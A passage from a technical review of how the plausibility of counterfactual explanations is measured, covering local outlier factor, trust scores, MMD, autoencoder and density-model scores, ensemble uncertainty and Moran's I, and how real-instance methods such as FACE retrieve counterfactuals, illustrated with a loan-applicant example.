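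An unusual applicant may still resemble other unusual applicants. The *local outlier factor*, or LOF, allows for this by comparing how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) introduced it in *LOF* to measure how much of an outlier each object is, rather than give it a yes-or-no label. Turbal and colleagues use it to compare counterfactuals with the training data. N(x′) denotes the k training cases nearest to x′.

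1. For each training case z, find d_k(z), the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For each neighbour z of x′, compute the reachability distance. This is the ordinary distance, or d_k(z) if that is larger:

$$r_k(x', z) = \max\{\|x' - z\|,\ d_k(z)\}$$

3. Take the inverse of the average reachability distance. The result is the local reachability density, which is high in crowded areas:

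$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x') = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in N(x')} r_k(x', z)\right)^{-1}$$

4. Average the neighbours' densities relative to that of x′:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in N(x')}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x')}$$

A value near 1 means that x′ lies in an area about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours. Higher values indicate an outlier, and values below 1 mean that x′ is in a more crowded area than its neighbours.

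With k = 1, every training case in the running example is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so each has a density of 1. P is 2 away from its nearest training case, so its density is 1/2 and its LOF is 2. R is 3 away from its nearest training case, so its density is 1/3 and its LOF is 3.

Because the comparison is local, applicants in a thinly populated area can score near 1 as long as their neighbours are about as spread out as they are. This works only if the group is large enough. If a group has only five similar applicants and k = 10, most of each applicant's neighbours come from outside the group, and all five can look like outliers.

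Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, object that standard LOF ignores class labels. The mistaken pocket at (1.5,1.5) gets a LOF of exactly 1, the value for an ordinary case, because its surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours, even though the people there were refused. Computing LOF from only the accepted applicants raises the value to 5.

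Papers report LOF in different ways. Turbal and colleagues give the mean over all counterfactuals, where lower is better. A mean can hide a few very poor results, since nine counterfactuals at 1 and one at 11 average the same as ten at 2. *CONFEX* (2025) turns LOF into a label, +1 for plausible and −1 for implausible, and averages it over 100 test points. Higher is then better, and an average of 0.6 means that 80% of the counterfactuals were labeled plausible. *P$^2$CE* (2026) discards counterfactuals that fail a different outlier test, but names LOF as a possible substitute.

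Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, compute LOF in a compressed representation of the data, on the grounds that density-based methods work better with fewer dimensions. This is reasonable when there are many features. But they take the neighbours from the set of counterfactuals, whereas Turbal and colleagues take them from the training data. Their LOF therefore detects counterfactuals that are unlike the other counterfactuals, but not necessarily ones that are unlike real people. If a method sent every applicant to the same impossible region, the counterfactuals there would be close together and score about 1.

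### Trust score

Delaney and colleagues recommend the *trust score* instead, because it uses the class labels. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, invented it to help people decide when to believe a classifier's prediction. They first drop a fixed share of the training cases in each class, those in the least crowded areas, because these may be outliers. They then divide the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. If d_c(x′) is the distance from x′ to class c, and the model predicts y′,

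$$T(x') = \frac{\min_{c \neq y'} d_c(x')}{d_{y'}(x')}$$

A higher score is better, and a score of 1 means that the two classes are equally near. The distance to a class can be the distance to its nearest case, the distance to its centre, or the average distance to several of its cases. Liedeker and colleagues average over the three nearest cases in L1 distance and describe no filtering step.

With one neighbour and no filtering, P is 3 away from the nearest refused applicant and 2 away from the nearest accepted one, so its trust score is 1.5. R is 9 away from the nearest refused applicant and 3 away from the nearest accepted one, so its trust score is 3. The trust score therefore ranks R above P, the reverse of the ranking by mean distance to the nearest cases.

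This happens because one measure is a distance and the other is a ratio of distances. P lies between the two groups, fairly near both. R lies beyond the accepted applicants, on the side away from the refused ones, so it is far from everybody but much further from the refused. If R moved further out along the same line, its trust score would fall slowly towards 1, but it would not score as low as P until it reached (17,4), and no applicant in the data has a first feature above 5.

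This happens because the trust score was designed to assess the classifier's label. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) restates the score's guarantee that, if the classes are reasonably well separated, a classifier with a high score on an input probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and one with a low score probably disagrees. Accepted is the sensible label for R, but this doesn't make R a realistic applicant. The score is much better at detecting the mistaken pocket, which scores 0.2 because it is 1 away from the nearest refused applicant and 5 away from the nearest accepted one.

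Delaney and colleagues tested whether trust scores can detect unrealistic inputs. They trained a neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave it test images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothes in the same format. The clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. The researchers also used LOF with ten neighbours to classify the images as within the distribution or as outliers. The mean trust score was 1.319 for images within the distribution and 0.971 for outliers. The network's own confidence was a poor indicator of realism, since the network often classified shirts as eights with about 99% confidence.

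The result supports using the trust score to detect inputs that resemble no class. A shirt is probably about equally far from every digit, which would put its score near 1. The result is less informative about counterfactuals like R, which are far from the data but clearly on one side of it. The split by LOF is also not an independent check, because LOF and the trust score both depend on distances to the same training images.

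### When a counterfactual is its own neighbour

A real-instance method returns an actual case from the data as the counterfactual. If that case is also among the cases used for scoring, its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. This affects some measures more than others, as the scores in the running example show. The last column gives the scores for the mistaken pocket under the flexible model.

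| Measure | P | Q, counting itself | Q, not counting itself | R | (1.5,1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to 2 nearest cases (lower is better) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Implausibility (lower is better) | 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 6 |
| LOF, k = 1 (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Trust score, 1 neighbour (higher is better) | 1.5 | infinite | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |

Counting a real case as its own neighbour lowers its mean distance to k neighbours by 1/k of the distance to its k-th nearest other case. With k = 1, every real case gets the best possible score, zero, however unusual it is. With k = 5, the advantage is smaller but remains. Counting the case itself has almost no effect on implausibility in a large dataset, because it adds only one zero to thousands of distances.

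Counting Q as its own neighbour doesn't affect LOF in this example. Q's distance to itself is zero, but the reachability distance can't fall below the distance from Q to the nearest other case, which is 1. The trust score is the most sensitive of the four measures. Using three neighbours, as Liedeker and colleagues do, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Q then scores 8 if it is counted as its own neighbour and 4 if it isn't.

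Delaney and colleagues report a trust score of 1.18 for a digit retrieved from the data as a counterfactual. If they had used the distance to the single nearest case and included the image itself, that distance would be zero and the score infinite. They must have used a different setting, but their paper doesn't give it, and readers need it to compare the figure with another method's.

A counterfactual taken from the training data has a distance of zero if it can be matched to itself. That zero doesn't measure how common such cases are in the population, which is what the score is supposed to estimate. An equally typical applicant who happened not to be in the data would get a worse score. The argument for allowing the match is that plausibility means resembling cases that occur, and this one did occur. Turbal and colleagues reason this way when they write that counterfactuals drawn from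 the data lie on the data manifold by construction. But if being in the data were enough to make a counterfactual plausible, there would be no need to measure its distance.

A fairer comparison removes the returned case from the training data before scoring it. Scoring some real accepted applicants who were kept out of the data also helps, because it shows what an ordinary case scores. P's score of 2.5 is poor if these applicants average about 1, which is Q's score once Q is removed from the data, but unremarkable if they average 2.5.

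### Comparing whole sets of counterfactuals

All these measures score one counterfactual at a time, so they can't detect a method that gives everyone the same advice. A lender that told every refused applicant to become Q would get excellent scores. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the whole set of counterfactuals x′₁ to x′ₘ with the real cases z₁ to zₙ of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues use this estimate of its square:

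$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(x'_i, x'_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x'_i, z_j)$$

The function κ, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two points. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. A lower score is better. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one that Altmeyer and colleagues use, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An estimate from a finite sample can be slightly above or below zero even when they are identical. If all the counterfactuals are the same, the first term takes its highest possible value, 1, so the score reflects the lack of variety.

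The kernel's length scale, which Altmeyer and colleagues fix at 0.5, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At this setting, in the usual form of the Gaussian kernel, two points 1 apart have a similarity of 0.135, and two points 3 apart have a similarity of about 0.00000002. Beyond that distance, MMD is almost the same for a somewhat unrealistic set of counterfactuals as for a very unrealistic one. This may be why their result for handwritten digits, where images are far apart, is so imprecise. They report a 70% increase in MMD, with a standard error of 218 percentage points.

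MMD also conflicts with proximity. If each refused applicant gets the nearest plausible profile, the profiles will mostly resemble accepted applicants who only just qualified. Each profile may be realistic, but the set differs from accepted applicants in general, and that difference makes it less plausible as measured by MMD. MMD fits the definition of a plausible counterfactual as a draw from the target class, but not the aim of asking people to change as little as possible.

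The choice between implausibility and MMD can change the apparent result of an experiment. Altmeyer and colleagues trained networks on counterfactuals generated during training, and compared the counterfactuals for these networks with those for ordinary ones. On census data, the new training had no detectable effect on implausibility, reducing it by 0.19% with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. It reduced MMD by 34%, with a standard error of under 6 points. They suggest that implausibility barely changed because the data has many categorical features, which make it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals for the training to work, but that doesn't explain why MMD improved. The training may have changed how the counterfactuals were spread out without bringing them closer, on average, to the target class.

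## Measuring plausibility with learned models of the data

Researchers can score a counterfactual by how well it fits a second model trained on the data, instead of comparing it with stored cases. The second model can capture how features depend on one another, which a plain distance ignores. But the score then also reflects the second model's mistakes.

### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the difference between the inputs and their rebuilt versions. If the code is short, the network can't copy everything, so it has to rely on regularities in the training data. With AE(x′) for the rebuilt version of x′, the reconstruction error is

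$$\|x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2$$

An autoencoder's possible outputs form a surface with no more dimensions than its code. If that surface follows the data manifold, the reconstruction error approximates the squared distance from x′ to the manifold. The error can overstate this distance because the network may not map x′ to the nearest point on the surface.

The simplest autoencoder for the running example is linear and has a code of one number. Trained on all seven applicants, it projects every input onto the line along which the applicants vary most, the diagonal where both features are equal. It rebuilds R, at (8,4), as (6,6), an error of 8. P and Q already lie on the diagonal, so their error is zero, as it would be for an applicant at (8000,8000). The real accepted applicant at (5,4) has an error of 0.5, which is worse than P's, although nobody in the data is like P.

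Larger autoencoders have the same weakness. Ideally, reconstruction error would rise wherever training data are sparse, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains, but ordinary training only lowers the error on the training cases and does nothing to raise it elsewhere. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct inputs far outside the data so well that obvious anomalies go undetected. It recommends searching for such inputs before relying on a trained autoencoder. A counterfactual method that minimises reconstruction error runs a similar search, but may return one of these inputs as an explanation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also warns against reading the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

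### IM1 and IM2

An autoencoder trained on all the data also ignores which class a counterfactual should resemble. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give an example in which a search that penalised reconstruction error altered a handwritten 5 until the classifier called it a 3. The result still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5. They therefore train a separate autoencoder on each class. If y is the original class and y′ the target class, their first measure is

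$$\mathrm{IM1}(x') = \frac{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y}(x')\|_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the target class's autoencoder rebuilds x′ better than the original class's does. The false 3 scored 1.81, while a convincing 6 made from a 5 scored 1.04. Even the convincing 6 was thus slightly easier to rebuild for the autoencoder trained on fives than for the one trained on sixes. In the full MNIST experiment, average IM1 stayed above 1 for all six versions of the search, ranging from 1.10 to 1.56.

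A low IM1 means that x′ fits the target class better than the original class, but x′ may fit both badly. Suppose two crude autoencoders each rebuild every input as the average applicant of its class, which is (4.5,4.5) for accepted applicants and about (1.33,1.33) for refused ones. IM1 is then 0.81 for P, 0.04 for Q and 0.24 for R. As with the trust score, R scores better than P because R is far from the refused applicants.

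The second measure compares two reconstructions with each other:

$$\mathrm{IM2}(x') = \frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x') - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}$$

Here AE is an autoencoder trained on all classes. Van Looveren and Klaise take a low value as a sign that the target class describes x′ as well as the whole dataset does. But the formula doesn't compare x′ with either reconstruction, so a meaningless input gets a perfect score if both autoencoders turn it into the same wrong image. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) found that IM2 did not differ significantly between junk inputs and real ones, and left it out of its evaluation.

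In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that an almost completely black image had a better (lower) IM2 than a legible 8. More generally, IM2 fell as they darkened images. The formula makes this likely. If black pixels have the value 0 and halving an image's brightness also halves both reconstructions, the numerator falls to a quarter and the denominator to a half, so IM2 halves.

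Hvilshøj and colleagues also scored the same MNIST counterfactuals twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with values from 0 to 1, retraining the autoencoders each time. IM2, multiplied by 100, rose from 0.17 to 1.47 for their own generative method and from 0.53 to 1.94 for Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, which steers the search towards typical cases of the target class. The denominator probably explains part of the rise, since a mostly black image has a much larger L1 norm when black is −0.5 than when it is 0. The generative method had the lower, and therefore better, score both times. But if two papers had used different pixel ranges, comparing the prototype method's 0.53 from one with the generative method's 1.47 from the other would wrongly suggest that the prototype method was better.

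IM1 worked reasonably well as an average on MNIST but not on photographs of faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods that changed whether a classifier detected makeup. IM1 was 0.98 for a plain gradient search, 0.99 for the prototype method and 1.03 for the generative method, whose images looked the most realistic. An autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can probably rebuild faces without it almost as well, which would push every ratio towards 1.

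They suggest checking whether a separately trained classifier, the "oracle", also assigns the counterfactual to the target class. For the faces, the oracle agreed on 90% of the generative method's counterfactuals, 83% of the gradient search's and 33% of the prototype method's. This check helps detect adversarial changes, which often fool only one model, but it too depends on an auxiliary model. For the gradient search's MNIST counterfactuals, agreement fell from 73% to 48% after the change in pixel values and the retraining.

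Training the autoencoders is also a practical burden, which DFKI lists among the caveats. A ten-class dataset needs ten class autoencoders for IM1 and an eleventh for IM2. Some classes are also easier to reconstruct than others, which skews comparisons between target classes.

### Likelihood under a density model

A density model gives each input an estimate of the density p(x), usually reported as its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*. The kernel density estimate described earlier is the simplest kind, but it needs a great many cases to fill a space with many features. A *Gaussian mixture* replaces the bump on every case with a small number of larger ones:

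$$p(x \mid y') = \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Each component j has a weight π_j, a centre μ_j and a covariance Σ_j, which sets its width and tilt. Whoever fits the model has to choose the number of components, and the bell shape may not suit the data.

The choice of model can change whether a counterfactual counts as plausible, even with four accepted applicants. The earlier kernel density estimate gives P a log density of −3.8 and R one of −7.2. A single Gaussian fitted to the same applicants gives −9.5 and −25.5. P has the higher density under both models, but it passes a threshold of −5 only under the kernel density estimate.

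A *normalizing flow* is more flexible. It learns an invertible function f that turns the data into points z = f(x) with a simple, known distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if incomes are Gaussian with an average of £30,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000, then f(x) = (x − 30,000)/10,000. The standard Gaussian density at zero is 0.399, and f shrinks every interval by a factor of 10,000, so the density at the average income is 0.0000399 per pound.

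In a *masked autoregressive flow*, a neural network predicts an average μ_i and a spread σ_i for each feature from the features that come before it. The network is "masked" because it lacks the connections that would let a feature influence its own prediction. For one layer,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \left[\log \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, 0, 1) - \log \sigma_i\right], \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

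Suppose that for people aged 22, the network predicts 2 years in the current job with a spread of 1. A 22-year-old with 20 years in the job then has a z of 18, which lowers the log-likelihood by 162. The flow penalises this impossible combination, which a range check would accept. Stacking several layers, with the features in different orders, allows the flow to model distributions with more complicated shapes.

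For its plausibility score, *CEL* uses the log-likelihood from a flow of this kind, which it fits to each class separately. It labels the classes by the classifier's predictions instead of the true outcomes. If the classifier wrongly approves many people who would default, those people count as examples of the approved class, and a counterfactual that resembles them can score well. The score therefore measures how well a counterfactual fits the people the classifier approves, while Altmeyer and colleagues wanted to measure how well it fits the people who repay.

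A flow trained on categorical features could raise the likelihood without limit by putting an ever narrower spike of density on each category's code. CEL prevents this with dequantisation, which adds noise to spread each category over a range of values.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) use a normalizing flow to estimate density in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*. They call a counterfactual plausible if its density within the target class is at least the median for the training data. This standard is strict, since about half of the real training cases would fail it. Their method almost always met it, but the method searches for counterfactuals with the same flow used to score them. The high pass rate therefore shows that the search works, but doesn't establish that the counterfactuals are realistic.

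Their results also show how far plausibility scores can disagree. On an artificial dataset of three clusters, a method that combines real cases had an average local outlier factor of 1.02, close to ideal, but an average log density of −35.5. A plain gradient search had a worse outlier factor, 2.24, but a much better log density, −9.5. Log density has no lower limit, so a few counterfactuals to which the flow assigns almost no density can greatly lower the average. The density is also specific to the target class, unlike the outlier factor.

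Like distances, these scores cannot be compared between datasets. The same method averaged 1.7 on data with two features and 44.4 on digit images with 64 features.

### When foreign data get a high likelihood

Density models of images often give high likelihoods to images unlike their training data, which should get low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and compared its likelihoods for new photographs from the collection with those for pictures of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. The photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300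 bits in favour of the house numbers.

A flow trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes, and two other types of generative model made the same errors. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term in the flow's formula, which favoured the house numbers, but flows that stretch every input equally had the same problem. They traced the difference partly to how much the images vary. Images that vary less can sit in the middle of the training distribution, where density is high.

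A region can have high density and still contain almost no cases. Suppose 100 independent features each have a standard Gaussian distribution. Density is highest at the centre, where every feature is average, and is about e⁵⁰ times higher there than at a typical case. Yet almost every case lies about 10 units from the centre, because hardly any case is close to average on all 100 features. Researchers disagree about whether this explains the failures with images. Some instead blame errors in the estimated density or low-level image features that different datasets share. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews the dispute.

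Better density models have not solved the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that deliberately worsening a density model steadily improved its detection of foreign data, and shows that a modern diffusion transformer can also fail badly. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained flows did at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, so an image's measured plausibility can depend on when the flow's training stopped. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several proposed corrections, including subtracting a measure of the input's complexity and testing whether its likelihood is typical instead of merely high. Changing the density model's input can also help. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*,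 Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) performed about as well as the best methods by estimating likelihood from the features a pretrained network extracts from an image instead of from its pixels.

The problem is much less serious for tabular data, which most work on recourse uses. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested flows on 47 tabular datasets and rarely found it. The paper attributes the difference from images to the number of features and how they are correlated. This supports using flows to score counterfactuals for loan applicants. However, a search that maximises likelihood under a flow will tend to find inputs to which the flow assigns too high a likelihood, and the anomalies in such tests were not chosen in this way.

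### Uncertainty as a substitute for density

Other measures avoid a separate model of the data and use the classifier's uncertainty. Only *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, is a natural stand-in for plausibility. It arises because many classifiers fit the known cases but make different predictions elsewhere. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes, and collecting more cases doesn't remove it. If applicants with the same profile repay half the time, even a perfect model can't predict which of them will.

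Delaney and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two. With y as the outcome and Θ as the model's parameters, which vary between models that fit the data,

$$\mathbb{V}(y \mid x') = \underbrace{\mathbb{V}\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid x', \Theta)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{V}(y \mid x', \Theta)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose two models predict y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If both give a 50% chance of repayment, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one model is certain of repayment and the other is certain of default, the total is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic.

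An *ensemble* estimates this by training several networks on the same data and comparing their predictions. Schut and colleagues average the networks' predicted probabilities and compute the entropy of the result:

$$h(x') = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y \mid x') \log \bar{p}(y \mid x')$$

Entropy is high in both two-model cases, so a high value doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. A low value requires the networks to be confident and to agree. Schut and colleagues want both kinds to be low because they want counterfactuals to be unambiguous as well as realistic. These are separate goals, since a house that one buyer would value above $300,000 and another below it is ambiguous but still realistic. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pursues the two goals separately, lowering epistemic uncertainty from the start of the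 search and aleatoric uncertainty only once the prediction has changed.

Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that there are data nearby. In the running example, suppose three rules accept applicants whose features sum to more than 5, 5.5 and 6.5, respectively. All three classify the seven real applicants correctly. They disagree about P, whose features sum to 6, but all accept R, whose features sum to 12. A measure based on disagreement would therefore rate R as more plausible than P. The same problem can arise with any ensemble of similar models, because they may extrapolate in the same way.

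Schut and colleagues tested their approach using IM1, so the evidence for one doubtful measure depends on another. On MNIST, their counterfactuals averaged 0.98, against 1.12 for the prototype method and 1.11 for an adversarial attack. Adding networks to the ensemble improved the score until there were about ten networks. On breast cancer records, they measured 2.81 for the prototype method, although Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94 and 0.88 for two versions of it on the same dataset. The gap may come from the search, the classifier or the autoencoders, and the score alone doesn't show which.

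*Monte Carlo dropout* takes less computation because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training. If it stays on afterwards, the same input produces a slightly different prediction on each run, and the spread of the predictions indicates epistemic uncertainty. Delaney and colleagues ran inputs through a digit classifier 100 times. For a 5 that the network had misread as a 3, the nearest real image in the target class got an average probability of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A counterfactual from the prototype method got 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The average probability had a correlation of about 0.78 with the trust score. The technique only works on networks with dropout layers.

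### Spatial autocorrelation and the target class

For images, there is a measure that needs no trained model at all. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, use *Moran's I*, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels of values x_i and average x̄,

$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

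The weight w_ij is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Two neighbours that are both brighter or both darker than average raise the score, and a bright pixel next to a dark one lowers it. An image with large areas of similar brightness scores close to 1, and random noise scores about 0. A one-pixel checkerboard also scores about 0 with these weights, because each inner pixel has four neighbours of its own colour and four of the other.

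The idea is that handwriting consists of continuous strokes, while bad counterfactuals often contain scattered dots. In one example, the original 7 scored 0.723. Three counterfactual 3s scored between 0.685 and 0.728, but another with a checkerboard pattern in a corner scored 0.451.

Kareem and colleagues tested five methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nine network architectures. They took 100 images and tried to turn each into every other class. The table gives their averages for MNIST. Similarity is the average structural similarity to training images of the target class. It is a variant of the implausibility measure described earlier, except that higher is better. C-Min-Edit, Min-Edit and PIECE all search with a generative network.

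| Method | Targets reached | Images with at least one target reached | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient search | 61% | 77% | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Prototype method | 67% | 100% | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

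The prototype method had the best IM1 and the worst scores on the other two measures. On CIFAR-10 it again had the best IM1, at 1.02, and the lowest Moran's I, at 0.50, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the other methods. Across individual counterfactuals, the rank correlation between IM1 and similarity was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. Moran's I and similarity were slightly more correlated, at 0.26 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

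Kareem and colleagues propose Moran's I as a diagnostic for noise, and it is useful for that. It doesn't use the training data or the target class, so a smooth blob can score as well as a digit. An adversarial image that differs from the original by a few faint dots gets nearly the same score. This may be why the plain gradient search, which made the smallest changes on MNIST, scored almost as well as the methods with a generative network. The measure also doesn't work for tabular data such as loan applications, because the columns have no natural neighbours.

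Whether the methods worked depended heavily on the target class. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some failures were due to time limits or software errors, but success rates still varied widely between targets when the researchers excluded attempts that timed out. An evaluation that lets each method pick the easiest target would hide most of these failures, as the table's second and third columns show.

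The target class can also distort plausibility scores, because the scores cover only the counterfactuals that reached their target. PIECE's averages come from the 27% of its attempts that succeeded, which were disproportionately easy changes such as 4 to 9. A method that also succeeded on hard changes could get worse plausibility scores just because it included them.

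## How real-instance and synthetic methods find counterfactuals

Real-instance methods take a counterfactual straight from the data, while synthetic methods construct a new point and try to keep it close to the data. Hybrid methods copy some feature values from a real case into the original input.

### Returning a real case

Explaining a prediction with a stored case is an older idea than counterfactual explanation. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) retrieved a past case that supported the prediction, because users can hardly dispute something that really happened. Their system altered the query's features one at a time, collected the model's predictions for the altered copies, and fitted a linear regression to them, giving more weight to copies closer to the query. It then used the regression coefficients to weight the features when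 it searched for the nearest stored case.

The counterfactual version looks for the nearest case with a different prediction, the *nearest unlike neighbour*. With D for the stored cases,

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in D,\ f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)} d(x, \tilde{x})$$

In the running example, the search returns Q for the refused applicant at (1,1). The search needs only the data and the model's predictions, so it works with any classifier. It always finds a counterfactual if the data contain at least one case with a different prediction.

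The What-If Tool, an open-source program from Google for inspecting models, works this way (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019, *The What-If Tool*). It divides each numeric difference by the feature's standard deviation. If two cases differ in a categorical feature, the distance is the probability that two random cases would share a value. A change therefore adds little distance when a feature has many common values. If ten job types are equally common, changing job adds 0.1, while changing the answer to a yes-or-no feature adds 0.82 if 90% of people have the same answer.

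Wexler and colleagues tried the tool on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. The network predicted a low income for one person with a capital gain of $3,411. The most similar person with a high-income prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. Raising the original person's gain to $20,000 also changed the prediction. The network had learned to associate small gains with a low income, and large gains, or often no gains, with a high one. The real case helped expose this pattern, but it would be strange to advise someone to have no capital gains.

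A nearest unlike neighbour may also be an outlier, or differ from the applicant in features she cannot change. Because the What-If Tool doesn't check true outcomes, it may return someone the model approved by mistake.

### Searching a graph of real cases

FACE, the path-based method of Poyiadzi and colleagues described earlier, avoids outliers by accepting only real cases in dense regions. With the negative logarithm as the weight, a link between cases i and j on the path costs

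$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \|x_i - x_j\|$$

where p̂ is the estimated density. A single jump of length 4 whose midpoint has a density of 0.01 costs 18.4. Two steps of length 3 at a density of 0.1 cost 13.8 together, so the longer route wins.

A variant avoids estimating density by linking each case to its k nearest neighbours and using the length of each link to indicate how crowded the area is. With k = 50, Poyiadzi and colleagues used it to find a path from a handwritten 0 to an 8 through a series of other zeros.

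The search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the lowest-weight path found so far. This only works if no link has a negative weight, but −log p̂ is negative wherever the density exceeds 1, which can easily happen when features run from 0 to 1. The published pseudocode also wrongly removes a link only if the two cases are too far apart and the step is permitted, so it would keep forbidden steps. It should remove a link if the cases are too far apart or the step is forbidden.

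A lender can store one graph for everybody and delete links for a particular applicant, such as those that involve a divorce. If she wants to set her own weights for different changes, the lender has to build a new graph. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation uses only a sample of the data because it stores an entry for every pair of cases. For 100,000 people, the full table would have ten billion entries.

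FACE works least well for people in sparse regions of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that allowing only short links improves the estimate of path length but excludes these people, some of whom belong to underrepresented groups. Its method instead builds a small graph between the person and a counterfactual it has already found, and can take long steps if the density along them is high enough. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also builds on FACE, using a model of how the features depend on one another.

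### The privacy cost of showing a real record

A lender that uses a real-instance method shows one customer another customer's record. Suppose a refused applicant learns that the model accepted a 52-year-old dentist from her village, and sees his income and debts. If the village has only one such dentist, she can identify him even without his name. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack.

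Their remedy is to make each explanation *k-anonymous* by coarsening its values until at least k people fit the description. They found that anonymising only the explanations gave better explanations than anonymising the whole dataset. But a coarsened value, such as an income of £30,000 to £50,000, may include people whom the model would refuse. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested k-anonymity with k = 2. It protected sensitive attributes better in most cases, but it greatly reduced validity.

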